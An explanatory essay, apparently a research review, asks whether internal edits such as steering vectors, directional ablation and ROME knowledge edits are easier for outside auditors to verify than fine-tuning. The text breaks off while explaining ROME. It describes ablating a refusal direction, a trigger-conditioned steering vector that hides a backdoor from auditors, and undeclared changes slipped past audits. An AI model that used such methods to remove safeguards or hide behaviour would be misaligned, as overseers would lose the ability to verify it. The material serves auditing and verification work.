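# Are edits made through a model's internal representations easier for outside auditors to verify than fine-tuning?

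## Two ways to change a model, and what an auditor is asked to confirm

Developers keep changing a large language model, a program that predicts text, after its first round of training to make it refuse dangerous requests, invent fewer facts, or sound less promotional. They can train it further on chosen examples or on people's ratings of its answers. They can also find a pattern in the model's internal numbers that goes with a behaviour as the model runs, and act on that pattern directly. Many researchers consider these internal edits more transparent than training, because a developer can often write down the whole edit in a few kilobytes and name it.

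That may not help an outside auditor, who did not watch the developer work. The auditor may have the model's full file, some of its internal numbers, or only the answers that any customer gets.

### Weights, activations and directions

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates each list in turn. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer does two calculations and adds the results to the numbers in the list. Attention draws in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (usually called an MLP) works on one token's list at a time. The model uses the list from the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

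The weights are the numbers in the layers' matrices. They are set during training and don't change with what the user types. The activations are the numbers in the list passed from layer to layer, which differ for every prompt and token. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta often used in this research, has about 7 billion weights in 32 layers, and its activation at each layer is a list of 4,096 numbers.

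Such a list is also a vector, an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Early work on steering models assumed that models represent concepts as straight lines in this space, so that moving further along the arrow means more of the concept. A vector that represents a concept or behaviour in this way is called a direction. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) treats the straight-line view as an assumption about geometry and also covers newer methods that drop it.

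Finding a direction takes little more than averaging. The developer collects prompts that show the behaviour ($D^+$) and prompts that do not ($D^-$), runs the model on all of them, records the activation $h(x)$ at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

If activations had only three numbers, and flattering text averaged (2, 5, 1) while plain text averaged (2, 1, 3), the flattery direction would be the difference, (0, 4, −2). With flattery, the first number stays the same, the second rises and the third falls.

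The method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) needs just one pair of prompts, such as "love" and "hate". Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs to average out the noise. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other in the letter of the opposite answer. They subtract the activations at that letter, which cancels most of what the two runs have in common. They tested a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, by asking Llama 2 7B about eating only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great idea when they added twice the vector at layer 13, and declined to recommend the diet when they subtracted the same amount.

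### What each method changes, and what the developer can hand over

What Panickssery and colleagues did to the dessert answer is steering. While the model runs, the developer adds a multiple of the direction to the activation at a chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the behaviour, and the weights do not change. The developer can give an auditor the vector, the layer, the strength $\alpha$ and a rule for which tokens get the addition (in this case every token after the user's prompt). The vector is specific to one model, so it is of little use to an auditor who doesn't know which weights it came from. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditors' tools, needed a separate steering vector for each model because the same prompts produce different activation differences under different weights.

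Directional ablation removes a direction. With $\hat r$ as the direction scaled to length one, the edit subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along it:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^\top x$$

The developer can do this at every layer while the model runs, or can apply the same formula to each matrix that writes into the travelling list, $W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W$, after which the model can no longer write anything along $\hat r$. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which used ablation to stop chat models from refusing requests, shows that the two versions are equivalent. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) adds that they correspond to different threat models, since one is in the software that runs the model and the other persists in its weights. An auditor therefore has to check both the software and the weights for the same vector.

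A knowledge edit is a small, computed change to a model's weights that targets a single stored fact. The best-known method, ROME, comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats one matrix in a middle layer as a lookup table from keys to values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes the steps for an edit that replaces the answer "France" with "England". The key is the input that the matrix receives at the last token of the fact's subject. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method of reducing error that is also used in training, then finds an output value that makes the model answer "England". Finally, ROME adds a matrix that maps the key to roughly that value. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that the added matrix is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one. The handover is therefore short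 again, consisting of the old fact, the new fact, a layer and two vectors. Each edit covers one fact in only one direction, so telling the model what Seattle's landmark is and telling it what the Space Needle is take two edits. A later method, MEMIT, makes many such edits at once.

A developer can also turn a steering direction into permanent weight changes. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this with rank-one changes to individual attention heads (the units that make up a layer's attention step) and MLP neurons. A developer using this method would give the auditor the steering vectors and a list of components, each with a signed coefficient showing how much the edit strengthens or weakens it.

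Fine-tuning produces different material for an auditor to check. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model examples of the desired answers, measures how probable they are under the model, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make them more probable. The auditor could receive the dataset, the training settings and the new weights, which for Llama 2 7B are billions of numbers, most of them very slightly changed. Fine-tuning can use the same data as a steering edit. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the multiple-choice questions they had used to make their steering vectors. Fine-tuning took ten minutes on two graphics processors, while making a vector took less than five minutes on one.

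Nor does fine-tuning have to be bulky. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a form of it that freezes the original weights and trains a thin addition to them, a product of two narrow matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a matrix width of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as typical. The two thin matrices then hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, while the full matrix has almost 17 million. For each matrix the developer adapts, a LoRA therefore holds as many numbers as sixteen steering vectors. Size alone cannot explain why a steering vector would be easier to check than a LoRA.

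Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a second model. People compare pairs of answers, the second model learns to predict their preferences, and an algorithm adjusts the first model until it scores well with the second. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes the true reward, which is assumed to capture what people prefer, from the learned proxy that training actually maximises. The developer could give an auditor the comparisons, the proxy, the prompts and the new weights. But the aim of the change is now encoded in the proxy, a neural network that itself needs explaining, and Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) point out in *Features as Rewards* that a flexible reward model can fit the same limited data in many ways.

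Some methods combine the two approaches. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) train LoRA matrices to push activations towards a target shifted along a direction. Prasad and colleagues run reinforcement learning with a reward that small classifiers compute from the original model's activations. In both cases the developer can show an auditor a direction or a classifier as well as the trained weights, but explaining the direction or classifier does not by itself explain the weights.

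### One claim, four questions

Suppose a company runs a customer-service model and announces that it has made the model less prone to flattery. It may have subtracted a flattery direction at layer 13 with a strength of 2, or fine-tuned the model on 5,000 support conversations with the compliments edited out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and the company's announcement makes or assumes more than one claim.

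The identity question is whether the declared change is the one in the system customers use. The company could show the auditor a genuine vector and serve a model without it. The system can also change after the audit, and Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Changing the steering doesn't even require a new model release. Wehner and colleagues list among steering's advantages that a developer can switch it on or off, or adjust it for each request.

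The target question is whether the change does what its description promises, which depends on what "flattery" means. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how sycophancy emerges in training, uses a judge to score answers from 0 to 100 for sycophancy, defined to include flattering mediocre work, agreeing with false claims and caving in to pressure. A model's score could fall because it agrees less, even if it compliments customers as much as before. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the two behaviours can change separately. They computed one direction for exaggerated praise of the user and another for agreement with the user's false claims. The two directions were nearly at right angles in every layer they examined (a cosine below 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), and steering along either one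 left the other behaviour almost unchanged. The sycophancy vector of Panickssery and colleagues came from questions about opinions on politics and on language research, where the sycophantic answer is the one that matches the user's views. A company that used the same method would get a direction for agreement, and labelling it "flattery" would be an honest mistake.

The side-effect question is what else the declared change alters. The less flattering model might also stop apologising for late parcels, or start contradicting customers who are right. Success on the target doesn't show whether such side effects occurred, so *STR* (2026), which presents a method for reducing the side effects of steering, measures the two separately.

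The last question, completeness, is whether the company also made a change that it did not declare. For example, the release that cut the flattery might also have taught the model to push extended warranties. The announcement would then mislead even if every statement about the flattery edit were true and the edit had no side effects. Unlike the other questions, this one requires the auditor to search for a change without a description of it.

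### What the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes four kinds of access. Black-box auditors send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box auditors also see some internals, such as activations or the probabilities the model assigns to each word. White-box auditors have full access to the model and can fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access adds code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

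Other authors define grey-box and white-box access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box auditors typically do not get it. When judging a change to a model, it is therefore safer to list what the auditor has than to rely on these labels.

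| Access level | What the auditor holds in the flattery case | What the auditor can try with it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Replies to any message the auditor sends | Count compliments |
| Output probabilities | The chance the model gives each possible next token | Notice a drop in the odds of "Great question" before the replies change |
| Activations and supplied directions | The internal lists at chosen layers, and the company's flattery vector | Measure how far the activations lie along the vector |
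| Weights without a reference model | The changed model's full file | Run, steer or retrain a private copy |
| Weights with a reference model | The files from before and after | Subtract one from the other to get the weight difference, ΔW |
| Process records | Prompts, training conversations, reward model, logs | Repeat the procedure and look for material the company left out |

"Less prone to flattery" is a comparison, so to check the company's claim an auditor needs both the changed model and the reference model, meaning the model as it was before the change. The table where Casper and colleagues match techniques to access has no separate row for the reference model. The closest item in the longer inventory by Brundage and colleagues is "model families and lineage", which covers a model's checkpoint history. An auditor who compares the two models' weight files can still miss the edit entirely.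 If the company steers the model while it runs, ΔW is zero and the change is in the serving software.

### The case that edits are more transparent

The transparency claim comes mainly from Zou and colleagues, who present representation engineering, their name for reading and controlling a model through its activations, as a "top-down" approach to making AI systems transparent. The contrast with training often comes from people who work on steering. Panickssery and colleagues, for instance, write that how RLHF, fine-tuning and prompting work "is often opaque". Wehner and colleagues say more cautiously that representation engineering "may offer" more interpretable control.

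In its strongest form, the claim is that a steering edit is simple enough for a person to keep in mind, since it consists of one vector, one layer and one strength. An auditor with the weights and the prompts can recompute the vector and should get the same numbers up to rounding, because averaging involves no random training run. The edit's label is a hypothesis about what the vector does, and the auditor can test it by intervening. Adding the vector should increase flattery, subtracting it should reduce flattery, and removing it restores the old model. A fine-tuning dataset offers none of these advantages. It records what the developer wanted, but training changes a mass of unlabeled weights.

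Much of the argument about intervention comes from Zou and colleagues, who ask for evidence beyond correlation: whether behaviour changes when a pattern is stimulated or suppressed, what the model loses when the pattern is removed, and what returns when it is put back. They argue that a method of reading activations deserves more trust if it also gives control, because the evidence is then causal. They also ask whether fine-tuning removes bias or hides it. Llama 2's chat models, trained with RLHF, tended to give safe-sounding answers to questions that touched on social bias, but a request to answer as succinctly as possible could bring out a biased answer. Subtracting a bias direction held up better under such rewordings, which they take as a sign that the edit works closer to the source of the bias. The demonstrations are few, but this kind of evidence would be useful to an auditor.

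A table in Sun and colleagues' paper marks Steer2Edit as having "component interpretability" and supervised fine-tuning and LoRA as lacking it. Steer2Edit qualifies because its list of coefficients shows where the edits fall. The safety and truthfulness edits are mostly on a few attention heads, while edits that shorten the model's reasoning are spread over neurons in many layers. Sun and colleagues suggest that this kind of understanding can "facilitate auditing".

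The same column has a cross for Zou and colleagues' representation engineering, another for the steering method of Panickssery and colleagues, and a third for AlphaEdit, a knowledge-editing method. So two of the claim's main proponents disagree about which edits it applies to. By the standard of the Steer2Edit table, an ordinary steering vector is no more interpretable than a fine-tune, because it does not show which parts of the model carry the behaviour. The ticks and crosses are also Steer2Edit's own classification of the methods. Neither paper gives an outsider an edit and measures what they can confirm. Sun and colleagues do caution that edited models may circulate without clear provenance, and they want wide testing of every edit for safety and capability.

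### The opposing expectation

A sceptic can grant that the edit is short and still doubt that this helps an auditor much, because a description of the edit doesn't tell the auditor what its effects will be. The vector enters at layer 13 of a 32-layer model, and its effects depend on the later layers, on billions of weights that nobody has labelled, and on what the customer typed. Similarly, a one-character change to a computer program is easy to describe but can have effects that are hard to predict.

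Researchers who build on steering report that its effects are hard to predict. According to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), most work measures side effects only after applying the edit, and earlier studies found that similarity between vectors predicts the results of steering poorly. Steering may also have unexpected effects on the behavior it targets. When Panickssery and colleagues subtracted the sycophancy vector in the larger, 13-billion-weight Llama 2, the average probability of the sycophantic answer fell from 0.63 to 0.56, as intended. But adding the vector also lowered the probability, to 0.60. With 50 test questions, that second drop may be noise, but nobody could have predicted it by inspecting the vector.

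The label can also go beyond the evidence. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested an anti-sycophancy direction in Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, against other directions scaled to disturb unrelated text equally. None of 320 random directions changed the behaviour as much. The study then rebuilt the direction 320 times from the same example pairs, each time swapping the labels within a random selection of pairs. Four of these rebuilt directions changed the behaviour more than the original, enough for the original to miss the threshold set in advance. All four pointed much the same way as the original, so the miss does not refute the label. An auditor could confirm that the direction has an effect, but would have weaker evidence than the label implies for what that effect is.

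None of this makes fine-tuning easier to check. A dataset describes what went in, just as a vector does, so the sceptic's objection applies to both. The sceptic denies that being short and having a name gives the vector much advantage on the target and side-effect questions, since the auditor has to run the model in either case. The vector may have no advantage at all on completeness, because a company can hand over an accurate 4,096-number file and not mention the warranties.

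## What the algebra shows: when an edit and a fine-tune are the same change

Proponents and sceptics of the transparency claim both treat an internal edit and a fine-tune as different things to hand to an auditor. Inside a single layer, the two can be exactly the same change. Most of a transformer's arithmetic repeats one step, in which a layer takes a list of numbers $h$, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a fixed list $b$, called the bias:

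$$h' = Wh + b$$

A developer who wants to change this step has to change $W$, or $b$, or both:

$$h' = (W + \Delta W)h + (b + \Delta b)$$

### One formula for steering and training

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, describe steering, LoRA and ordinary training as changes to a layer's weights $W$ and bias $b$. Steering changes the layer's output from $Wh + b$ to $Wh + b + \alpha v$, which is the same as changing the bias by $\Delta b = \alpha v$ with $\Delta W = 0$. LoRA sets $\Delta W = BA$ and leaves the bias unchanged. Local fine-tuning, their term for training some of the weights and freezing the rest, changes both $W$ and $b$.

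Subtracting the old output from the new one gives the shift in the activations:

$$\Delta h' = \Delta W\,h + \Delta b$$

The shift $\Delta b$ is the same for every token of every prompt, while $\Delta W h$ depends on $h$, so it can point in different directions for a question about late parcels and a question about refunds. Both edits and fine-tunes can produce either kind of shift. Directional ablation and knowledge edits change $W$, as LoRA does, and a developer who trains only biases is making steering vectors.

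This matters when an auditor compares files, because a company could write $\alpha v$ into the bias and ship the result as an ordinary model instead of steering while the model runs. The auditor could then find the vector by subtracting the original bias from the new one. The conversion is exact only if the company steers every token. In the dessert experiment, Panickssery and colleagues added their vector only after the user's prompt, which a bias can't reproduce because it applies to every token.

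The forms differ enormously in size. For one matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a typical width for a model of 7 or 8 billion weights:

| Change | What it alters | Shift in the output | Numbers needed to write it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | $b$ | $\alpha v$ | 4,096 |
| Directional ablation | $W$ | $-v(v^\top W h)$ | 4,096, if the reader has $W$ |
| Rank-64 LoRA | $W$ | $BAh$ | 524,288 |
| Full update | $W$ | $\Delta W h$ | 16,777,216 |

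Ablation usually changes all 16.8 million entries of the matrix, but the change can be described with only 4,096 numbers. An auditor can therefore infer little from the number of changed weights about how long an accurate description of the change would be.

Xu and colleagues also measured whether the three forms respond alike as their strength changes. They changed one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT and one of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, multiplied each change by a factor $m$, and varied $m$ from negative to positive. Each query had a matched pair of answers, one showing the target trait and one showing its opposite. Preference is the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Utility is the log-odds of their combined probability, and it falls when the model starts to produce incoherent or off-topic text. If the model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, preference is ln 3, or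 about 1.1, and utility is ln(0.04/0.96), or about −3.2.

The curves had similar shapes for steering vectors, LoRA and local fine-tuning. Preference rose in a nearly straight line for small $m$, then levelled off. Utility peaked near $m = 0$ and declined on both sides. One formula explained over 95% of the variation in most settings and at least 83% in all of them. It assumes that the change pushes activations along a preferred direction and also away from the region the model can handle. The formula has nine adjustable numbers, so its close fit is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems, but the raw curves are similar whether or not the formula is right. Xu and colleagues trained the weight changes in a single layer, however, and a fine-tune that changes every layer might behave differently. Both measures are also based only on the matched pair of answers, so two changes with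 the same curves could still differ in all their other effects.

### Reading a direction out of the weights

A matrix small enough to work by hand shows what an auditor could learn from the weights alone. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $v$ has length one and there is no bias. To ablate $v$, the developer first computes $v^\top W = (1.2,\ 3.0)$, which measures how strongly each input number feeds the output along $v$. The weight difference is then

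$$\Delta W = -v(v^\top W) = -\begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 1.8 \\ 0.96 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 1), the original matrix gives (3, 3) and the edited one gives (0.48, −0.36). As expected, the edited output is at right angles to $v$, because 0.6 × 0.48 − 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.

Suppose the developer says nothing and the auditor has both matrices. The auditor subtracts the original from the edited matrix to get $\Delta W$, whose columns are (−0.72, −0.96) and (−1.8, −2.4). Both columns lie on the same line, so $\Delta W$ has rank one, and dividing either column by its length gives $v$ = (0.6, 0.8), up to sign. The auditor can then compute $v^\top W$ from the original matrix. It matches the other factor of $\Delta W$ exactly, which identifies the change as an ablation, since a knowledge edit would have a different second factor. If gradient descent had produced the same $\Delta W$, the auditor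 would have recovered the same $v$ by the same steps.

The auditor can't tell from the pair (0.6, 0.8) whether $v$ represents refusal, flattery or something else, and the weights don't contain the prompts that might explain it.

The recovery also depends on the rank being one. A LoRA of rank 2 adds two columns times two rows, and infinitely many different pairs of directions give the same sum, since for any invertible matrix $R$

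$$BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A)$$

The auditor can recover the plane that the two directions span, but not which two directions in it, if any, represent concepts. A standard decomposition would pick a pair based on size and orthogonality, but concepts need not be arranged that way. At rank 64, the same ambiguity covers a 64-dimensional space. A rank-one change doesn't have this ambiguity, so it is easier to read as well as shorter, and the same is true of a rank-one LoRA.

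### From a steering vector to a weight edit in three steps

Steer2Edit works within this rank-one form. Sun and colleagues give each component, meaning one attention head's output matrix or one MLP neuron's output column, a change

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, u k^\top$$

and then derive the output direction $u$, the input direction $k$ and the strength $\lambda$ in turn.

For the output direction $u$, they require that the edit never move the component's output at right angles to the steering vector $v$. For any direction $z$ perpendicular to $v$, the movement along $z$ is $\lambda (z^\top u)(k^\top h)$. Since $k^\top h$ is nonzero for some input, $z^\top u$ must be zero for every such $z$, so $u$ must be a multiple of $v$.

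The input direction $k$ determines which inputs trigger the edit, because the shift is proportional to $k^\top h$. The component already contributes $v^\top W h$ along $v$, an amount that varies with the input. Sun and colleagues choose $k$ so that the edit's contribution correlates as strongly as possible with the existing one, which makes $k$ a multiple of $W^\top v$. When $v$ has length one, the edit multiplies the component's existing output along $v$ by $1 + \lambda / \lVert W^\top v \rVert$. In the two-by-two example, $W^\top v$ is (1.2, 3.0), with length 3.23, so a strength of $\lambda = 3.23$ doubles the component's output along $v$. A strength of −3.23 cancels that output, which is directional ablation again.

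The strength depends on how well the component's average output lines up with $v$. Writing $\mu$ for the average input and $g$ for the cosine between $v$ and $W\mu$, the rule is

$$\lambda = \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho a,\ 0)}{\rho(1-a)}$$

where $\rho$ limits the total amount of editing and $a$ sets how sparse it is. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $a = 0.8$, values inside the range searched for attention heads in Llama 2 7B, any head with a cosine below 0.16 gets no edit, and a head at 0.20 gets a strength of 1.

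At equal performance on unrelated tasks, Steer2Edit's edits beat the best of three steering methods by 17.2% on refusing jailbreak attempts, 9.8% on preferring true answers and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning, with two models tested for each goal.

The theorems give an auditor one exact check. For a given input, the edit moves the component's output only along $v$, and the auditor can confirm this without running the model by testing whether every column of $\Delta W$ is a multiple of $v$. All heads in one layer share the same $v$, so their combined change to the layer's output matrix also has rank one. An auditor with the weight files from before and after the edit could recover the direction and then each head's coefficient, even without the company's notes.

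The guarantee covers only the component's own output. Later layers process the shift nonlinearly and may turn a movement along $v$ into movement in any direction. Steer2Edit also edits many layers at once. A head in layer 20 receives inputs that the edits in layer 5 have already altered, so its output changes in ways that the theorem for that head doesn't cover. Every candidate edit satisfied the same theorems, but Sun and colleagues still tested whether the edited models worked. They started from a grid of five values for each of three settings, tried every combination on 20 short prompts, and threw out any edited model that repeated itself, failed to respond or produced nonsense.

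### Where the equivalence stops

The formula for one matrix is exact, but a whole MLP includes a nonlinear step. For that case, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive an approximate equivalence. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the MLP computes

$$\mathrm{GLU}(h) = W_d\big(\phi(W_g h) \odot W_u h\big)$$

The MLP multiplies its input $h$ by two matrices, $W_g$ and $W_u$, applies $\phi$ to one of the results, multiplies the two entry by entry ($\odot$), and multiplies the product $m$ by $W_d$. To first order, meaning that products of small quantities are dropped, a small shift $\Delta h$ of the input changes the output through the terms $W_g \Delta h$ and $W_u \Delta h$. Small changes to the weights act in the same places through $\Delta W_g h$ and $\Delta W_u h$. Fine-tuning also adds the term $(\Delta W_d)m$, which a shift of the input generally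 can't reproduce but a shift added after the MLP can.

The match holds only while the changes are small. The neglected part grows with the square of the change, so doubling an edit roughly quadruples the error. The matching shift also depends on the input, since $\Delta W_g h$ differs from prompt to prompt. Adila and colleagues therefore use "steering", in most of their experiments, to mean a small trained network that computes a shift from each activation. With at most 0.04% as many weights as the model, these adapters came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, on average over six benchmarks. A version with one fixed vector per layer, which is steering in the usual sense, fell 1.7 to 4.7 points short depending on the model. Its worst results included a drop of 11.8 points for Qwen 3 4B on ListOps, a test of long nested calculations.

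Even the adapters can't do everything that fine-tuning can, and the reverse is also true. A layer adds the MLP's contribution to its input $x$ and outputs $x + W_2F(x)$, where $F$ is what the MLP has computed before its last matrix. Training $W_2$ rescales or mixes $F(x)$ but leaves $x$ unchanged, while a linear adapter placed after the sum acts on $x$ and $F(x)$ together. Suppose $x$ is a single number, $F(x)$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise, and the developer wants $2x + F(x)$. At $x = -1$ the target is −2, but $F$ is zero there, so the fine-tuned layer gives −1 whatever its weight. The adapter can reach −2 by doubling the layer's output, but it then gives 4 at $x = 1$, where the target is 3. Using both methods together can produce the target. The proof holds $F$ fixed, and real training can alter it, though Adila and colleagues expect the obstacle to remain whenever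 $F$ cannot approximate a linear function.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, tested the conversion in the other direction, by turning LoRAs into steering vectors. They take the derivative of a layer's activations with respect to the LoRA's strength and average it over many prompts. The resulting vector does what the LoRA does, as long as the strength is low and the effect doesn't vary much with the prompt. They prove bounds on the error from the LoRA's strength and the error from variation between prompts. Their LoRAs made three small models answer in laboured analogies, in bullet points or in archaic language. The vectors, added at one layer, produced the requested style 42.6% to 46.4% of the time on average, while the combined LoRAs at all layers did so 78.2% to 79.9% of the time. Because the number of layers differed, this comparison can't show how much the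 conversion itself lost. The converted vectors still did better than vectors computed by the method of Panickssery and colleagues, which reached 27.4% at the same layer.

### Fine-tunes that behave like steering vectors

Algebraically, a fine-tune can be equivalent to adding a steering vector, and in some experiments it nearly was. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied cases where Gemma 3 12B inferred things its fine-tuning data never stated. For instance, the model was trained always to take the risky option, on data that never used the word "risky", and it then described itself as risk-seeking. In another task, the training data gave only distances and compass bearings from "City 12345", and the model identified the real city.

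Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRAs on a single layer and recorded what each one added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. A rank-64 LoRA can combine 64 directions, but in the tasks they examined this way, the 40 additions almost all lay along one line, with cosines close to 1 ignoring sign. They then extracted that direction and used it as a steering vector, which worked, though less reliably than the LoRA. Vectors trained from scratch did as well as the LoRAs or better. They chose single-layer LoRAs because these were easier to study, and on the city and function tasks, LoRAs across all layers hardly generalised at all. The finding doesn't show that an ordinary fine-tune adds only one direction.

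Results are more mixed for reinforcement learning on mathematics. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze four models and trained only one vector per layer, with a reward for correct final answers. They compared this with full fine-tuning in 16 combinations of model, training set and test set. The vectors equalled or beat full fine-tuning in six and trailed by up to 6.9 points in the other ten. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained and tested on school word problems, both methods raised accuracy from 66% to 87.2%. Where the vectors fell furthest behind, a rank-4 LoRA usually made up most of the difference, so some of what the models learned depended on the input.

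Sinii and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models could already reason and that training amplified the ability. Their interpretation depends on a working assumption that a vector can only strengthen abilities the model already has. Part of the gain may also come from better formatting. The reward required the answer in a box, and two of the untrained models scored around 1% on the word problems, which is hard to explain by weak arithmetic alone.

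The closest match comes from image and video generators. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) took eight public models that other developers had improved with reinforcement learning, in some cases using scores learned from people's preferences. They froze each original model, added vectors after its layers that were the same for every prompt, and adjusted those vectors until the model's predictions resembled those of the improved version. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors contained 288,768 numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the largest LoRA produced by the reinforcement learning.

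The vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the reward gain on six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% on two video models. They also reproduced side effects, such as duller colours and less variety among images for the same prompt. As a control, Meral and colleagues fitted vectors to random changes that matched the trained ones in layout and were comparable in effect. The vectors removed 69% to 87% of the mismatch for the trained changes and 33% to 44% for the random ones, so the changes produced by reinforcement learning were unusually close to constant shifts.

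The weight difference, however, was not a vector. When Meral and colleagues cut two of the LoRAs down to their largest rank-one part, only 43% and 63% of the gain survived. An auditor who subtracted the files would find a change of rank 32, and the method that recovered (0.6, 0.8) would not work on it. To find out that the change acts like a constant shift, the auditor would have to fit one and measure how much it explains. Meral and colleagues claim only that such a shift is enough to reproduce most of the gain, not that the improved models work by means of one.

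The vectors did worse on models that had learned a new subject from a few pictures. On fine-tunes for six fictional people, they recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, while a LoRA with the same number of weights recovered 81% to 91%. For four existing fine-tunes, including a cat toy and a cactus character, the vectors reproduced the general look but missed details such as the toy's painted face and the cactus's thorns.

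These results suggest that a constant vector suffices when the model already has the concept, as Gemma does with risk and real cities, and falls short when training has to supply something new, like the face of a person who doesn't exist. The difference between reinforcement learning and supervised training explains the results less well, because the risk and city experiments used supervised training and still ended up close to a single direction. If having the concept is what matters, an auditor should expect a change of tone, such as less flattery, to compress into a single vector better than a change that adds knowledge, though no experiment here tested this on flattery.

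### What comes from the form of a change, and what from the way it was made

Several advantages that proponents credit to steering come from the form of the change. An auditor who has the reference model can also strengthen, reverse or remove a LoRA or a full update, as Xu and colleagues did when they varied $m$ for trained weight changes. The auditor can read off a single direction only if the change is rank-one or a change of bias, and training can produce either if the developer restricts the update to that form in advance.

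An edit made by averaging does have one advantage for auditors, who can recompute the vector and so confirm that it contains nothing else. Trained vectors lack this advantage because retraining can produce a different vector. When Wang and colleagues retrained a vector for the same task with different random seeds, they got vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions. Meral and colleagues likewise got almost the same improvement in rendering text from two sets of vectors with a cosine similarity of only 0.33. An auditor who retrained a vector and got a different one therefore could not tell whether the company had been honest about the original.

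Developers also have a reason to prefer trained vectors, which are harder to recompute than averaged ones, because trained vectors have worked better in tests. On a two-choice test of psychopathic tendencies, where the unchanged models scored 50%, Xu and colleagues' averaged vectors reached 53% and 55%, while trained vectors reached 88% to 99%. The gap was smaller on a power-seeking test, where the averaged vector raised Gemma's score from 1.87 to 2.95 out of 4 and trained vectors raised it to between 3.30 and 3.62. In the image models, averaging the difference between the old and new activations recovered 12% to 79% of the reward gain, always well below the fitted vectors.

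A small change can also have a complex effect. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make Gemma choose risky options only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. They added the same vector at the last token of every prompt, whether or not the trigger was present, and the model behaved conditionally with almost perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. Their preliminary explanation is that the vector changes the last token's attention query so that it picks up the trigger when there is one. An auditor who had the vector, knew the layer and confirmed that the company applied it to every prompt would have a complete description of the edit, but could still miss the backdoor.

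## Experiments on finding knowledge edits in the weights

An auditor who has both the original and changed versions of a weight matrix can subtract one from the other and, if the change has rank one, read its direction from the difference. Often the auditor has only the changed version, because the company keeps the original private or the model changed hands several times before anyone checked it. Most experiments on detecting changes without the original involve knowledge edits. Some of these edits leave a mark strong enough for an auditor to find, while others leave almost none.

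### How ROME writes a fact

Suppose someone wants a model to complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". With $k$ as the key for "Marie Curie" and $v_*$ as an output that makes "krypton" likely, ROME's rank-one change to the matrix $W$ is

$$W' = W + u\,r^\top, \qquad u = v_* - Wk, \qquad r^\top k = 1$$

The edited matrix maps the key $k$ to the new value $v_*$, since $W'k = Wk + (v_* - Wk) = v_*$. For any other input $x$, the output changes by $(r^\top x)u$, and ROME computes $r$ to keep $r^\top x$ small on ordinary text.

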